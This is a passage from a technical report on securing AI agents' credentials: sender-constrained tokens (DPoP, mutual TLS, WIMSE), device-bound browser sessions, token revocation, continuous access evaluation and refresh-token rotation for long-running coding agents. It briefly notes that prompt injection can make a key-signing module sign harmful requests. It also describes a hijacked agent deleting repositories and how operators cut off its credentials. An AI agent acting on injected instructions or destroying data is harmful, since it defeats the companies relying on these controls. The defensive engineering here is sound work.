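5. The service checks the proof and compares the public key in it with the token's fingerprint.

The proof in step 4 has these main fields:

| Field | What it contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | The agent's public key | Signing with a different key |
| htm | The request's method, such as GET for reading | Reusing the proof to write or delete |
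| htu | The web address, up to any question mark | Reusing the proof at another address |
| iat | The time of signing | Reusing the proof much later |
| jti | A unique identifier | Using the proof twice, if the service keeps a record |
| ath | A hash of the access token | Using the proof with another token |

The standard lists 12 checks for the service to make. Some concern only the format, such as whether the request carries exactly one proof. The rest verify the signature and compare the fields above with the request and token.

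A thief who has only the token can generate a new key pair and sign a valid proof with it, but the service refuses the request because the token is tied to the fingerprint of the agent's key.

### Replayed proofs and proofs made in advance

A thief who captures a whole request has both the token and a proof, and can send them again. This works only for the same method and address, and only while the service accepts the proof, which should be for seconds or minutes. A service can also store each proof's identifier and reject repeats. At 1,000 requests a second and a one-minute limit, it would store 60,000 identifiers at a time. One server can do this easily, but Fett and colleagues point out that several servers behind one address may not share a record, so a proof already used at one could work at another.

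The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. If a thief captures a request that posts a comment, and the service accepts the same proof twice, the thief can reuse the proof to post a different comment.

Someone who controls the agent's machine for a few minutes can do better by signing proofs with future dates. If the service accepts each proof for one minute, 60 proofs cover an hour of requests to one address, even after the intruder has lost access. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and uses them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls.

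A nonce, an unpredictable value chosen by the service, prevents this. The service refuses the agent's first request and returns a nonce, and the agent tries again with a new proof that includes it. The service can send later nonces with its ordinary replies to avoid further delays. If it changes the nonce every five minutes and rejects old ones, no proof made in advance works for more than five minutes.

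Nonces are optional. Without them, proofs made in advance still stop working when the access token expires, because each contains that token's hash. A thief with a refresh token could use a prepared proof to get a new access token, but would have no prepared proofs for using it, because the new token didn't exist when the proofs were made. Fett and colleagues therefore advise issuers to keep access tokens short-lived where services don't use nonces.

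### Certificate-bound tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705; Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) ties the token to the connection instead. TLS is the encryption behind "https" addresses. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the agent presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer records a hash of the agent's certificate in the token, and the service refuses the token on any connection that uses a different certificate.

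The agent proves possession of its key when it opens a connection, so it doesn't have to sign each request. TLS also protects the body of the message, which DPoP's proof doesn't cover. But many companies put a proxy in front of their services that ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one. The service then doesn't see the agent's certificate unless the proxy forwards its details, and the service has to trust that those details are accurate.

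### Proof tokens for workloads

Workload identity, which an agent uses to get its first credential from a broker, has the same weakness when the identity document is a bearer token. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards, is drafting a replacement. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines the identity as either a certificate for mutual TLS or a signed token containing the program's public key. Under the draft, the token should last for hours, and programs must never use it as a bearer token.

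*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) defines a short-lived proof that a program signs for each request and sends with the token. The proof resembles DPoP's, but it establishes who is calling, not what the caller may do. It also doesn't have to record the request's HTTP method, so a thief who captured the proof for reading a file could use it to delete the file, if the program is allowed to delete it and the service doesn't reject reused proofs.

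Both documents are still drafts. Campbell and Schwenkschuster's latest version is dated 27 August 2026, and the draft on credentials dates from 30 October. The minutes of the IETF group's July meeting record no progress on the proof token since the previous meeting, though its authors planned to finish it before the next one, in San Francisco. Software for the certificates is much further along. Campbell and colleagues list four implementations:

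| Implementation | Identity certificate | Identity token |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Widely used | Beta |
| Defakto Security | In production | Alpha |
| Teleport | In production | Research |
| wimsey | Alpha | Alpha |

At the July meeting, Yaroslav Rosomakho also asked the group to adopt a draft on AI agents that combines the group's own credentials with SPIFFE and OAuth. Most speakers supported it, and a chair promised a call for adoption soon. Otsuka and colleagues had found in April that the draft's security sections were unfinished.

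### Device-bound browser sessions

Agents that work through a web browser usually authenticate with a session cookie, a string that the browser sends with each request after the user logs in. The cookie can be copied even if the login required a strong password and a second factor.

Google developed Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) to deal with this. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that the browser generates a key pair in the computer's security hardware, which never releases the private key. The website issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove that it holds the private key before it gets each new one. The cookie is still a bearer token, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. DPoP doesn't have this weakness, but DBSC is easier for websites to adopt because they only have to add a way to register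 the key and a way to renew the cookie.

Chrome users on Windows got Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in April 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was on by default for Google's business customers and available to personal accounts. In August, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* that Google had extended it to Macs.

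Few other websites seem to use Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) yet. Report URI, which helps companies monitor their websites' security, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September. Helme (2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*) believes this is one of the first live deployments outside Google. Microsoft has experimental support in a preview of ASP.NET Core, its toolkit for building websites (Lock, 2026, *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core*).

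Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in theft of the Google sessions that DBSC protects, but give no figure. An agent's browser may also run on a rented server that lacks suitable hardware for storing keys. Google is still exploring keys held in software for such machines.

### Four thefts

How much a sender-constrained token helps depends on what the thief can reach. This table assumes that the service requires a DPoP proof with every request:

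| Theft | Bearer token | Sender-constrained, key in a file | Sender-constrained, key in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token copied from a log | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Token copied from a vendor's database | Succeeds | Fails, unless the thief also gets the key or the vendor's login secret | Fails, unless the thief gets the vendor's login secret or can use the key |
| Malware that copies files | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
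| Malware that can ask the key to sign | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds while the malware runs |

Theft from a log is the easiest kind to defend against, provided that the log doesn't also contain the proofs. Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid software from logging proofs by default, because a thief might replay one. A thief who reads the log eight minutes later would usually be too late to do this, but one who tries stolen credentials within ten seconds might succeed.

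If a company like Salesloft had used DPoP and kept the private key outside its database, access tokens copied from the database would have been useless to a thief. But DPoP doesn't tie refresh tokens to the key pair when the vendor has its own login at the issuer. The issuer relies on that login instead, so that the vendor can change keys without asking every customer to approve the connection again. A thief with both the refresh tokens and the vendor's login secret could generate a new key pair and get access tokens that work with it. The vendor could prevent this by replacing the login secret with a private key held in hardware.

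Malware that can read the agent's files can usually copy the token and any key stored there, and use both on another machine. Ackerman and colleagues write that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system, and a key in an ordinary file has the same problem. Malware can't copy a key out of a security chip by reading files.

But a chip will also sign requests from malware using the agent's account. The attacker can use it to sign proofs, then send them with the stolen token from another computer. Keeping the key in hardware still limits how long the attacker has access. Suppose an agent on a laptop has a refresh token that lasts 30 days, and the owner removes the malware after two hours. An attacker who had copied the key could keep renewing access for the rest of the 30 days, but one who relied on the chip would lose access when the malware was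 removed. If the service doesn't use nonces, that access could last until the last access token expires at the latest.

This assumes that the intruder hasn't obtained tokens for a different key. Fett and colleagues warn that code running inside a web application may be able to start a new login without the user noticing and tie the resulting tokens to the attacker's key. An agent that can get new tokens without a person's approval might be vulnerable to the same attack.

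Prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to copy a token or key. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping signing keys in a separate module, much as the healthcare design does with API keys. The module would still sign a harmful request if its rules allowed it.

### Obstacles in practice

The coding agent can't use most of this, because GitHub's installation tokens and Atlassian's API tokens are bearer tokens. AWS is a partial exception. Programs sign each request with the secret part of an AWS key but never send the secret itself, so someone who sees a request doesn't learn it. But the secret is ordinary text, and anyone who copies it from a configuration file can sign requests from anywhere.

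Fett and colleagues expect a service that doesn't support DPoP to accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token. This makes it easier to switch services over one at a time, but the token has no added protection at those that haven't switched. A service that supports both types must refuse a DPoP token that arrives without a proof, or a thief could leave the proof out. For agents without their own login at the issuer, the issuer can also tie just the refresh token to a key and keep issuing bearer access tokens, which protects the longer-lived credential without changing the services.

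Nobody seems to have published figures on how many agent tools require sender-constrained tokens. Otsuka and colleagues note that MCP has added support for OAuth 2.1, which allows both sender-constrained and bearer tokens. They also note that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, leaves authorization to other standards. An agent that uses either protocol may therefore still send bearer tokens.

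Proxies cause problems for DPoP as well as for mutual TLS. If the agent signs a proof for a public address and a proxy forwards the request to an internal one, the addresses don't match and the service refuses the request. Campbell and Schwenkschuster allow a company to agree on a fixed value to use instead of the address. The service has to take that value from its own settings and not from the request, which an attacker could forge. Any proxy that decrypts traffic can also see the token and proof, and could replay them.

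An agent that runs for a few seconds can generate a key in memory and never write it to disk, which protects the key from malware that only copies files but not necessarily from malware that reads memory. Campbell and colleagues recommend a new key for each identity token unless hardware protects the key, and they warn against putting private keys in the images from which a company starts its programs. Every agent started from such an image would have the same key. The service can't determine from the identity token alone whether the key is in hardware, so a company that requires hardware protection needs separate evidence.

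Signing in software takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond, and the proof in Fett and colleagues' sample request adds about 500 characters. Security chips are much slower. If a chip needs 100 milliseconds per signature, it can sign at most ten requests a second, which 50 busy agents on one machine could easily exceed. DBSC avoids this by signing only when a cookie needs renewal, which is six times an hour if cookies last ten minutes. With DPoP, a company could use the chip only to prove the agent's identity to the issuer, and sign requests with a temporary key in memory. Malware that copied the temporary key could then use the access token elsewhere, but only until the token expired.

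## Cancelling a credential before it expires

If a company learns that someone has copied its agent's token, it will want to cancel the token immediately. Its ability to do so depends mostly on how the service checks tokens.

A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But the issuer can't change a token after signing it, so a service that never contacts the issuer will accept the token until it expires. If the service has to look up each token with the issuer instead, the issuer can cancel a token by deleting its record, but has to answer a query for every request agents make.

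Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) say in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* that the faster a company wants to cancel tokens, the more records it has to keep and the more messages its systems have to exchange.

### Revocation requests

The OAuth standard RFC 7009 lets a program tell the issuer that it no longer needs a token. An agent that finishes early could use it to cancel its own token. The program sends the token along with its own login details, and the issuer checks that the token belongs to that program before cancelling it. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

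The issuer also reports success when it receives an invalid token, because such a token doesn't work anyway. A script that accidentally cuts off the last few characters of the token would therefore get a success reply while the real token still worked.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the standard for cleaning up unused tokens, not for dealing with theft. It requires sending the issuer the token to be revoked, and a security team often has no copy of a stolen one. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft by Parecki, lets the team name a user instead. The issuer must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. Revoking the user's access tokens is optional because some issuers can't do it.

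A success reply under this draft means only that the issuer has started revoking credentials. A team that mistakes it for confirmation that revocation is complete might create new credentials while the thief still has access, which is how gradual rotation fails. Parecki also warns that anyone who can send revocation requests can log users out of everything, so the credential used to send them should permit nothing else.

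### Asking the issuer at each use

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a way for a service to ask the issuer whether a token is still active. The reply can also include the token's scope and expiry time. This works for signed tokens too, though the service then loses the advantage of checking them locally.

An agent that makes 1,000 requests in ten minutes would cause 1,000 queries to the issuer. If the service saves each answer for a minute, that drops to about ten, but a token cancelled just after an answer can work for another minute. Richer leaves this choice to the system's designers and notes that highly sensitive services can choose not to save answers. If the issuer goes offline, a service that saves no answers has to refuse every agent or accept tokens unchecked.

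Entra ID, Microsoft's service for logins and tokens, supports neither RFC 7009 nor these queries. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on the security firm ERNW's blog, Insinuator, Microsoft considers an extra message for every request too much overhead.

### Lists of cancelled tokens

A service can also download a list of cancelled tokens and check it locally. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a compact format for this list, which the IETF is preparing to publish as a standard. Each token contains its position in a row of bits, and the bit at that position shows whether the issuer has cancelled the token. At one bit per token, a list covering a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes, and compression makes it much smaller if the issuer has cancelled few of them.

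A published list of cancelled tokens is always slightly out of date. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every five minutes and tells services to keep each copy for five minutes. A token cancelled just after one list comes out won't appear until the next. A service that downloads the old list just before the new one comes out will rely on it for another five minutes, so the cancelled token can work for almost ten. The service can avoid most of that extra delay by downloading each list soon after it is scheduled to come out. Even then, a list published every five minutes does little for tokens that last only five minutes.

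### Refusing sessions that began before a given time

An AWS temporary credential stays valid until it expires, but AWS checks its permissions at every request, and an operator can remove those permissions. This is why two pages of AWS's documentation seem to contradict each other. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke the credentials, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke them.

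AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a policy like this to a role:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T09:20:30Z"}
    }
  }
}
```

If the operator presses the button at 09:20:00, AWS refuses every request from sessions of that role that began before about 09:20:30. The extra 30 seconds give the policy time to spread through AWS's systems. Sessions that begin later work normally. The button therefore stops a thief who copied a session's credentials, but a hijacked agent that can still assume the role can request a new session, so the operator also has to block the agent from assuming the role.

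The operator can stop one agent without interrupting others that use the same role by writing a policy that denies its session by name. This is easy if the broker used the ticket number as the session name. But if the agent uses that session to assume another role, it can choose a new name. Agents are easier to stop if the broker also sets AWS's "source identity" field, which nobody can change once it is set and which carries over to later roles. These policy changes can take a few minutes to work, and if a storage bucket's own policy grants access, the operator has to add a denial there too.

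### Continuous access evaluation

In continuous access evaluation (CAE), the issuer notifies services when something has changed, so they don't have to check. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains standards for online identity, finalised three specifications for sending these notifications. The Shared Signals Framework covers how messages travel between companies, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers messages about sessions, and a third covers messages about changes to accounts.

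Microsoft released its own version, based on CAEP, to all customers in January 2022. Suppose an agent reads an employee's mail through Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, and an administrator revokes the employee's sessions at 10:00. Microsoft gives this sequence:

1. Earlier that morning, the agent's software gets an access token from Entra ID. Its request states that it can handle a refusal before the token expires.
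2. At 10:00 the administrator revokes the sessions, and Entra ID sends a message about this to Exchange Online.
3. The agent sends its next request with the same token.
4. Exchange Online checks the token as usual, then checks whether it has received any revocation message about this employee.
5. It finds one, refuses the request and tells the agent's software to get a new token.
6. The software sends its refresh token to Entra ID, which requires the employee to log in again.

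Disabling the account or changing its password also triggers a message, as does Microsoft's own risk detection flagging the user. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) specifies what a "session revoked" message contains. The message identifies the user or session, and can include when and why the session was revoked and whether a person or an automatic policy caused it. The profile mentions "robotic users" as well as human ones, and Olivier (2026) reports that the working group is extending the standards to AI agents.

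Services can also enforce rules about network location. Exchange Online keeps a copy of the company's list of allowed IP addresses, so it can refuse a token used from any other address without waiting for a message.

### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft's access tokens last about an hour by default. With Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), they can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this doesn't weaken security because events end a session when necessary. It had tried shorter lifetimes but found they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

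Microsoft aims for services to react almost immediately but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day. ERNW tested four services by sending a request every ten seconds after each type of event until the service refused:

| Service | Usual time until refusal |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
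| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |

Location rules took effect immediately in every test, while risk detection often took two to five minutes, even at the faster services. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so these figures are rough, but all are well within Microsoft's 15 minutes.

The limited coverage of Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is a bigger problem than its speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 supported CAE, and seven of those issued the longer-lived tokens that CAE allows. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, showed no support. The program requesting a token also controls whether CAE applies, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token that stays valid after most of the events that would cancel a CAE token. ERNW's blog, Insinuator, therefore recommends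 tying refresh tokens to a device.

Agents with their own identities get less protection than agents using an employee's account. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for software covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to its services. CAE also excludes managed identities, which Azure creates so that developers don't have to store a password.

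### How long a thief keeps access

For a thief who can't renew the token, there is a simple upper limit:

access after theft ≤ the smaller of (remaining lifetime) and (detection + decision + propagation)

Detection is the time until someone notices the theft, decision is the time from then until they cancel the token, and propagation is the time from then until every service refuses it. The table compares a one-hour token and a 24-hour token, both stolen as soon as the issuer creates them. Where the company can cancel a token, decision and propagation together take 15 minutes.

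| Time to detect the theft | One-hour token, no revocation | 24-hour token, with revocation | One-hour token, with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours 15 minutes | 1 hour |

The long token is safer here if the company detects the theft within 45 minutes. Its advantage is small, though, because most thefts happen some time after a token is issued. If the theft comes at a random point in the token's life, the one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average. The thief can use the 24-hour token for an average of about 25 minutes if detection takes ten minutes, and about eight hours if it takes ten hours.

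In practice, detection often takes even longer. At the European Commission, the first alerts came five days after the theft. A 24-hour token would have expired by then, so being able to revoke it would have made no difference.

### Whether short expiry is enough

Some organisations rely on expiry because they can't cancel access tokens. The UK's Ministry of Justice, in its *Token Lifetime Policy*, doesn't let its developers extend tokens from one hour to eight, because it couldn't end a compromised session before the token expired. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, prefers Microsoft's long tokens and calls a short token that can only be stopped at renewal "the weaker deal".

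Graslie is right if the company detects thefts quickly and every service acts on the signals. ERNW's tests suggest that services often fail to act on them, and the breaches described earlier suggest that companies often fail to detect thefts quickly. However, a company using Microsoft's system can have both short-lived tokens and early cancellation. Insinuator found that setting any limit on how often users must log in returns CAE tokens to the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. These tokens can still be cancelled in response to events, as in the last column of the table.

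Short expiry can replace revocation of an access token if a thief can't renew the token, the token expires before anyone could realistically cancel it, and the company can tolerate what the thief could do in that time. A five-minute token that permits reading one folder of logs probably qualifies. If cancellation takes 15 minutes to reach every service, the token would expire first. For the same reason, some certificate issuers don't revoke their shortest-lived certificates.

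If the thief has a refresh token or the agent's login to a broker, someone still has to revoke that credential. Revocation is also more useful when software detects the misuse. If a monitoring program detects an agent deleting repositories ten seconds into its task, an hour-long token is still valid for almost the full hour. Cancelling it within a minute could save most of the repositories, which would probably all be gone by the time the token expired.

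### Stopping a running agent

The quickest way to stop an agent is usually to end its process. But that doesn't affect a token someone has already copied, or an agent that runs on another company's servers. The operator also has to stop the agent from getting new credentials, and should do this before cancelling the old ones, because an agent whose token is refused will often request another.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes two ways to cancel agents' credentials early in Entra ID. An administrator can disable one agent's identity, or the "blueprint" from which the company creates such identities. The administrator can also apply a policy that blocks new tokens for every agent in the company. Agents that act through their own user accounts need a separate policy. Some agents made with older Microsoft tools have ordinary application identities, so a policy aimed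 at agent identities would presumably miss them. Microsoft recommends testing these policies in a mode that only reports what they would block, and a company has to do that before an emergency.

Blocking new tokens doesn't cancel the ones the agent already has. Microsoft notes that an agent using two MCP servers typically needs a separate access token for each, and the two may expire at different times. A tool may also have exchanged the agent's token for one of its own. If that token stays valid after the agent's is cancelled, the operator has to cancel it separately.

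Stored copies of revoked credentials can cause failures in agents that should keep running. AWS's command-line tool saves credentials until their original expiry time, so it may keep presenting the old ones after an operator revokes a role's sessions. Healthy agents then fail until someone deletes the saved copies. Software can get stuck in a similar way if it doesn't understand Microsoft's refusal of a credential before it expires.

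Requests already in progress may continue after a token is cancelled. A service normally checks the token when a request arrives, so cancelling it at 10:00 may not stop a large export that began at 09:59. PostgreSQL connections can stay open after Vault deletes the database user, and Microsoft warns that people editing a shared document may keep access until they close it. Operators should therefore close connections and cancel running jobs themselves. They also need to look for anything the agent created that works without its token, such as a rented server or a new access key.

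Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage too, for example if it has updated only half the records in a database. Cancelling a credential because of a false alarm can also take a while to undo. When an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, Microsoft estimates that SharePoint Online and Teams take about 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange Online 35 to 40 minutes.

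## Credentials for agents that run for hours or days

Expiry can also stop an agent that is working properly. Suppose a developer asks the coding agent at 18:00 to move the login service to a new database library, approves its access to their accounts, and goes home. The job will take 30 hours, but the first access token expires at 19:00. The agent will need new tokens throughout the night, while the developer is asleep.

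### Four designs

The simplest approach is to give the agent one access token that outlasts the job, so it needs no code for renewal. Domino, whose platform hosts workspaces for data scientists, tells users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to create a token that lasts about a year and store it in an environment variable. The same token works in any number of workspaces at once. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* also recommends fixed credentials, in the form of API keys, for most automated jobs that use its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI explains elsewhere that API keys are simpler to set up and replace.

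For jobs that have to run under a person's own Codex account, the agent holds a refresh token. Codex stores it in auth.json with the access token. If the last renewal was more than about eight days ago, Codex renews both tokens before it starts work. If a service refuses a request, Codex also renews them and retries it.

A broker can hold the refresh token instead and give the agent only access tokens. Several companies sell such brokers. Alternatively, the agent can hold no credentials between steps and request a new one for each step, as it does with Vault's database users.

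| Design | What a thief gains by copying the agent's credentials | When the user loses some rights | What breaks at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long access token | Access until the token expires or someone revokes it | The token may keep the old rights until it expires | The agent stops until someone installs a new token |
| Refresh token held by the agent | New access tokens until the refresh token stops working | The issuer can apply the change at the next renewal | Nothing, until the refresh token expires and the user has to log in |
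| Refresh token held by a broker | One access token, plus more if the thief can pose as the agent | The issuer or the broker can apply the change at the next renewal | The same, but a broker outage also stops renewals for every agent |
| New request for each step | Access for one step, plus more if the thief can pose as the agent | The broker can check before every step | Any step that takes longer than its credential lasts |

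A refresh token often gives more access than the access token issued with it. *OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Lodderstedt, 2025), the current security advice for OAuth, warns that a refresh token represents all the access the user granted to the program. Microsoft doesn't tie its refresh tokens to one service, so a program can use one to get access tokens for everything it has permission to reach. Narrowing the coding agent's access token achieves little if a thief can take the refresh token from the same file.

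Moving the refresh token to a broker fixes that but puts many users' tokens in one place, as happened at Salesloft. The last two designs work well together. The broker keeps the refresh token and gives the agent a narrower access token for each step, if the service supports narrower tokens.

### What the providers allow

How long the agent can work without a person depends on the provider. These limits come from AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, Auth0's *Configure Refresh Token Rotation*, Okta's *Refresh access tokens* and Microsoft. The limits for GitHub, Slack and Google's refresh tokens come from *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) by WorkOS, which sells a broker.

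| Provider | Access token or session | Refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| AWS roles | One hour by default, 12 hours at most; one hour at most for chained roles | None; the program requests a new session |
| GitHub apps acting for a user | 8 hours | 6 months |
| Slack, with rotation turned on | 12 hours | Replaced at each use |
| Microsoft | Usually 60 to 90 minutes; up to 28 hours with continuous access evaluation | 90 days; 24 hours for apps that run entirely in a web page |
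| Google | About one hour | Until unused for six months; 7 days for public apps still in testing |
| Okta | Set by the customer | No limit by default, unless unused for seven days |
| Auth0, with rotation turned on | Set by the customer | 30 days by default, one year at most |

Google's seven-day limit surprises developers because an agent that works in testing can stop a week later. In *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, a thread in a Google discussion group, a developer reports that renewals worked for about ten days and then failed, and asks whether the app's testing status was the cause. Nango, which sells software for connecting applications, says each user can have at most 100 live refresh tokens for one app. A company that logs the same user in again for every agent run could reach that limit.

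The 30-hour job needs three sessions if each AWS session lasts 12 hours. Sessions with chained roles, where one role assumes another, last at most one hour, so the job would need 30 of them. AWS exempts programs from the one-hour limit if they run on machines rented from AWS and use the role assigned to the machine.

Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* shows how the shorter limit can affect customers who didn't choose it. Spacelift runs jobs that set up cloud systems. If its own servers assume the customer's role, that counts as chaining, and jobs longer than an hour can fail. If the machine running the job assumes the role directly, a session can last 12 hours.

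### Tokens that expire during a task

The chaining limit can also make a job fail before an hour has passed. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes build jobs that requested AWS sessions as long as their own time limits. When a job's limit was over an hour, AWS rejected the request and the job couldn't upload its files. GitLab fixed this by capping the requested session length at one hour.

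An agent can stop working when its token expires during a long session. In *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a programmer describes leaving Xcode, Apple's programming tool, open for about a day with Claude connected. Claude then stopped working, with an expired-token error. Restarting Xcode didn't help, but logging out of Claude and back in did.

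That error was at least easy to understand. Scalekit, which sells login software for agents, points out that the effect of an expired token depends on how the tool reports the refusal, how the model interprets the report, and how the agent's software handles errors. If a tool turns every refusal into an empty result, for example, the coding agent might conclude that a ticket has no comments and carry on without them. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often expired tokens interrupt agents, so the evidence is mostly bug reports and vendor warnings.

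An agent can renew its token before it expires or wait until a service rejects it. tianpan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* (2026) argues for doing both. Renewing early doesn't help if someone has revoked the token or the agent's clock is wrong, while waiting for a rejection delays every call that needs the new token. WorkOS suggests renewing after about 75% of the token's lifetime, randomly adjusted by up to 5% of the lifetime in either direction so that tokens issued together don't all renew at once. For a one-hour token, that means renewing after 42 to 48 minutes.

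Resuming is harder when the machine is temporary. If Codex renews its tokens on a rented machine that the provider erases after each job, the job has to save the new auth.json elsewhere before it ends. Otherwise the next job starts with an old refresh token that may no longer work. If it doesn't, someone has to log in on a trusted computer and copy the new file across.

Codex can also continue an earlier run after a new login. But a saved conversation doesn't prove which changes reached the database before the interruption, so the agent's software should record each completed step and check the last one before continuing.

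### Refresh-token rotation and reuse detection

With refresh-token rotation, each refresh token works once. Whenever the issuer returns a new access token, it also returns a new refresh token and cancels the old refresh token. Lodderstedt requires issuers to use either rotation or sender-constrained refresh tokens for programs that can't keep a login secret, such as an agent that anyone can download.

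Rotation also lets the issuer detect theft, because it remembers which refresh tokens came from the same login. Auth0's *Refresh Token Rotation* gives this sequence:

1. A thief copies refresh token R1 from the agent.
2. The agent uses R1 and receives R2.
3. The thief tries R1, which the issuer has already cancelled.
4. The issuer cancels R2 as well, along with any other refresh token from that login.
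5. When the agent tries R2, the issuer refuses it, and the user has to log in again.

The issuer has to cancel R2, the token it issued in exchange for R1, because it can't tell whether the agent or the thief sent R1 the second time. If the thief uses R1 first, the thief receives R2, and the issuer cancels it when the agent tries to use R1.

In that second case, the thief has access until the agent next tries to renew, plus any time left on the thief's last access token. The wait for renewal is at most an hour for an agent that renews hourly, but it could be more than a week for Codex, which can go about eight days between renewals. Shorter access tokens therefore also help the issuer notice a stolen refresh token sooner.

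Refresh token rotation detects theft only while both the thief and the agent keep renewing. Duende Software (2024), which makes software for issuing tokens, calls rotation "not a very effective strategy" because a thief can watch the tokens change and wait until they stop. Suppose malware copies every refresh token a coding agent receives, and the agent finishes on Friday night. The thief can use the last token on Saturday without being detected, because the agent will never send that token again. An agent should therefore revoke its refresh token when it finishes.

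### Two workers and one refresh token

An agent can set off the theft alarm by itself. Suppose the coding agent runs two workers in parallel, and both read their tokens from one file:

1. At 02:00 the access token expires, and workers A and B both read refresh token R7 from the file.
2. A sends R7. The issuer returns a new access token and R8, and cancels R7.
3. A moment later, B sends R7 too.
4. The issuer takes this for theft and cancels R8. Okta also cancels every access token issued since the user logged in.
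5. Neither worker can renew again until the developer logs in.

If the developer sees the error at 08:00, the job has lost up to six hours even though nobody attacked it. WorkOS notes that the outcome depends on the provider. Google often doesn't return a new refresh token, so the same race there usually just produces two working access tokens.

Users of coding agents report this problem. *The Rotating Token Race*, from SAM's Journal, the log of a platform that manages coding agents, describes two Codex sessions on one project sharing a refresh token. SynapseAI's *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns* summarises a report from a Claude Code user whose main session kept losing its login after starting three or four parallel agents. The suggested workaround was to run no more than three agents and start them 30 seconds apart. In SynapseAI's *Frequent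 re-authentication required with multiple concurrent Claude Code sessions*, a user had to log in several times a day. Both Claude Code reports attribute the problem to a race condition, but neither proves it.

A lock, which only one worker can hold at a time, prevents most of these collisions:

1. The worker takes the lock.
2. It reads the stored tokens again.
3. If another worker has already renewed them, it uses the new access token and releases the lock.
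4. Otherwise it renews, saves both new tokens and releases the lock.

Without the second step, the workers take turns but still send the same old token. Codex had this kind of bug, which Chen describes in *Fix*, a note on a code change. A long-running Codex process could try to renew with the refresh token in its memory after another process had already replaced the one on disk. The fix makes the process check the disk first. Another code change, *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior*, includes a message telling users that "your refresh token was already used" and that they need to log in again.

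Locks shared between machines usually have a time limit, so that a crashed worker can't block the others forever. WorkOS describes a case where worker A takes a ten-second lock and then freezes. The lock expires, worker B takes it and renews the tokens, and then A resumes as if it still held the lock. WorkOS recommends storing a version number with the tokens and saving new ones only if that number hasn't changed. This stops A from overwriting newer tokens, but A can still send the old refresh token to the issuer.

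Having a single process do all the renewing is safer because the workers never see the refresh token. A broker can do this for agents on many machines. Even then, if the issuer cancels refresh token R7 and sends its replacement, R8, but the connection drops before R8 arrives, the renewer has only R7, and trying again with it looks like theft.

Issuers can allow for this with a grace period. Okta lets the previous refresh token work for another 30 seconds by default, and customers can set this anywhere from zero to 60. Auth0 has a similar setting but leaves it off by default. Aaron Parecki (2021), writing about Okta's version, thought the grace period was a bad idea for security but said many customers asked for it because mobile networks are unreliable. During the grace period, a thief can use the old token without triggering reuse detection.

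Cloudflare (2025) calls strict single use "fundamentally flawed" for the same reason. Its software for issuing tokens keeps two refresh tokens valid for each login: the one the program last used and its replacement. A program that never received the replacement can try again with the old token, however much later. But a stolen token also stays valid until the program uses its replacement, which is an hour later if the program renews hourly.

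### When the grant ends

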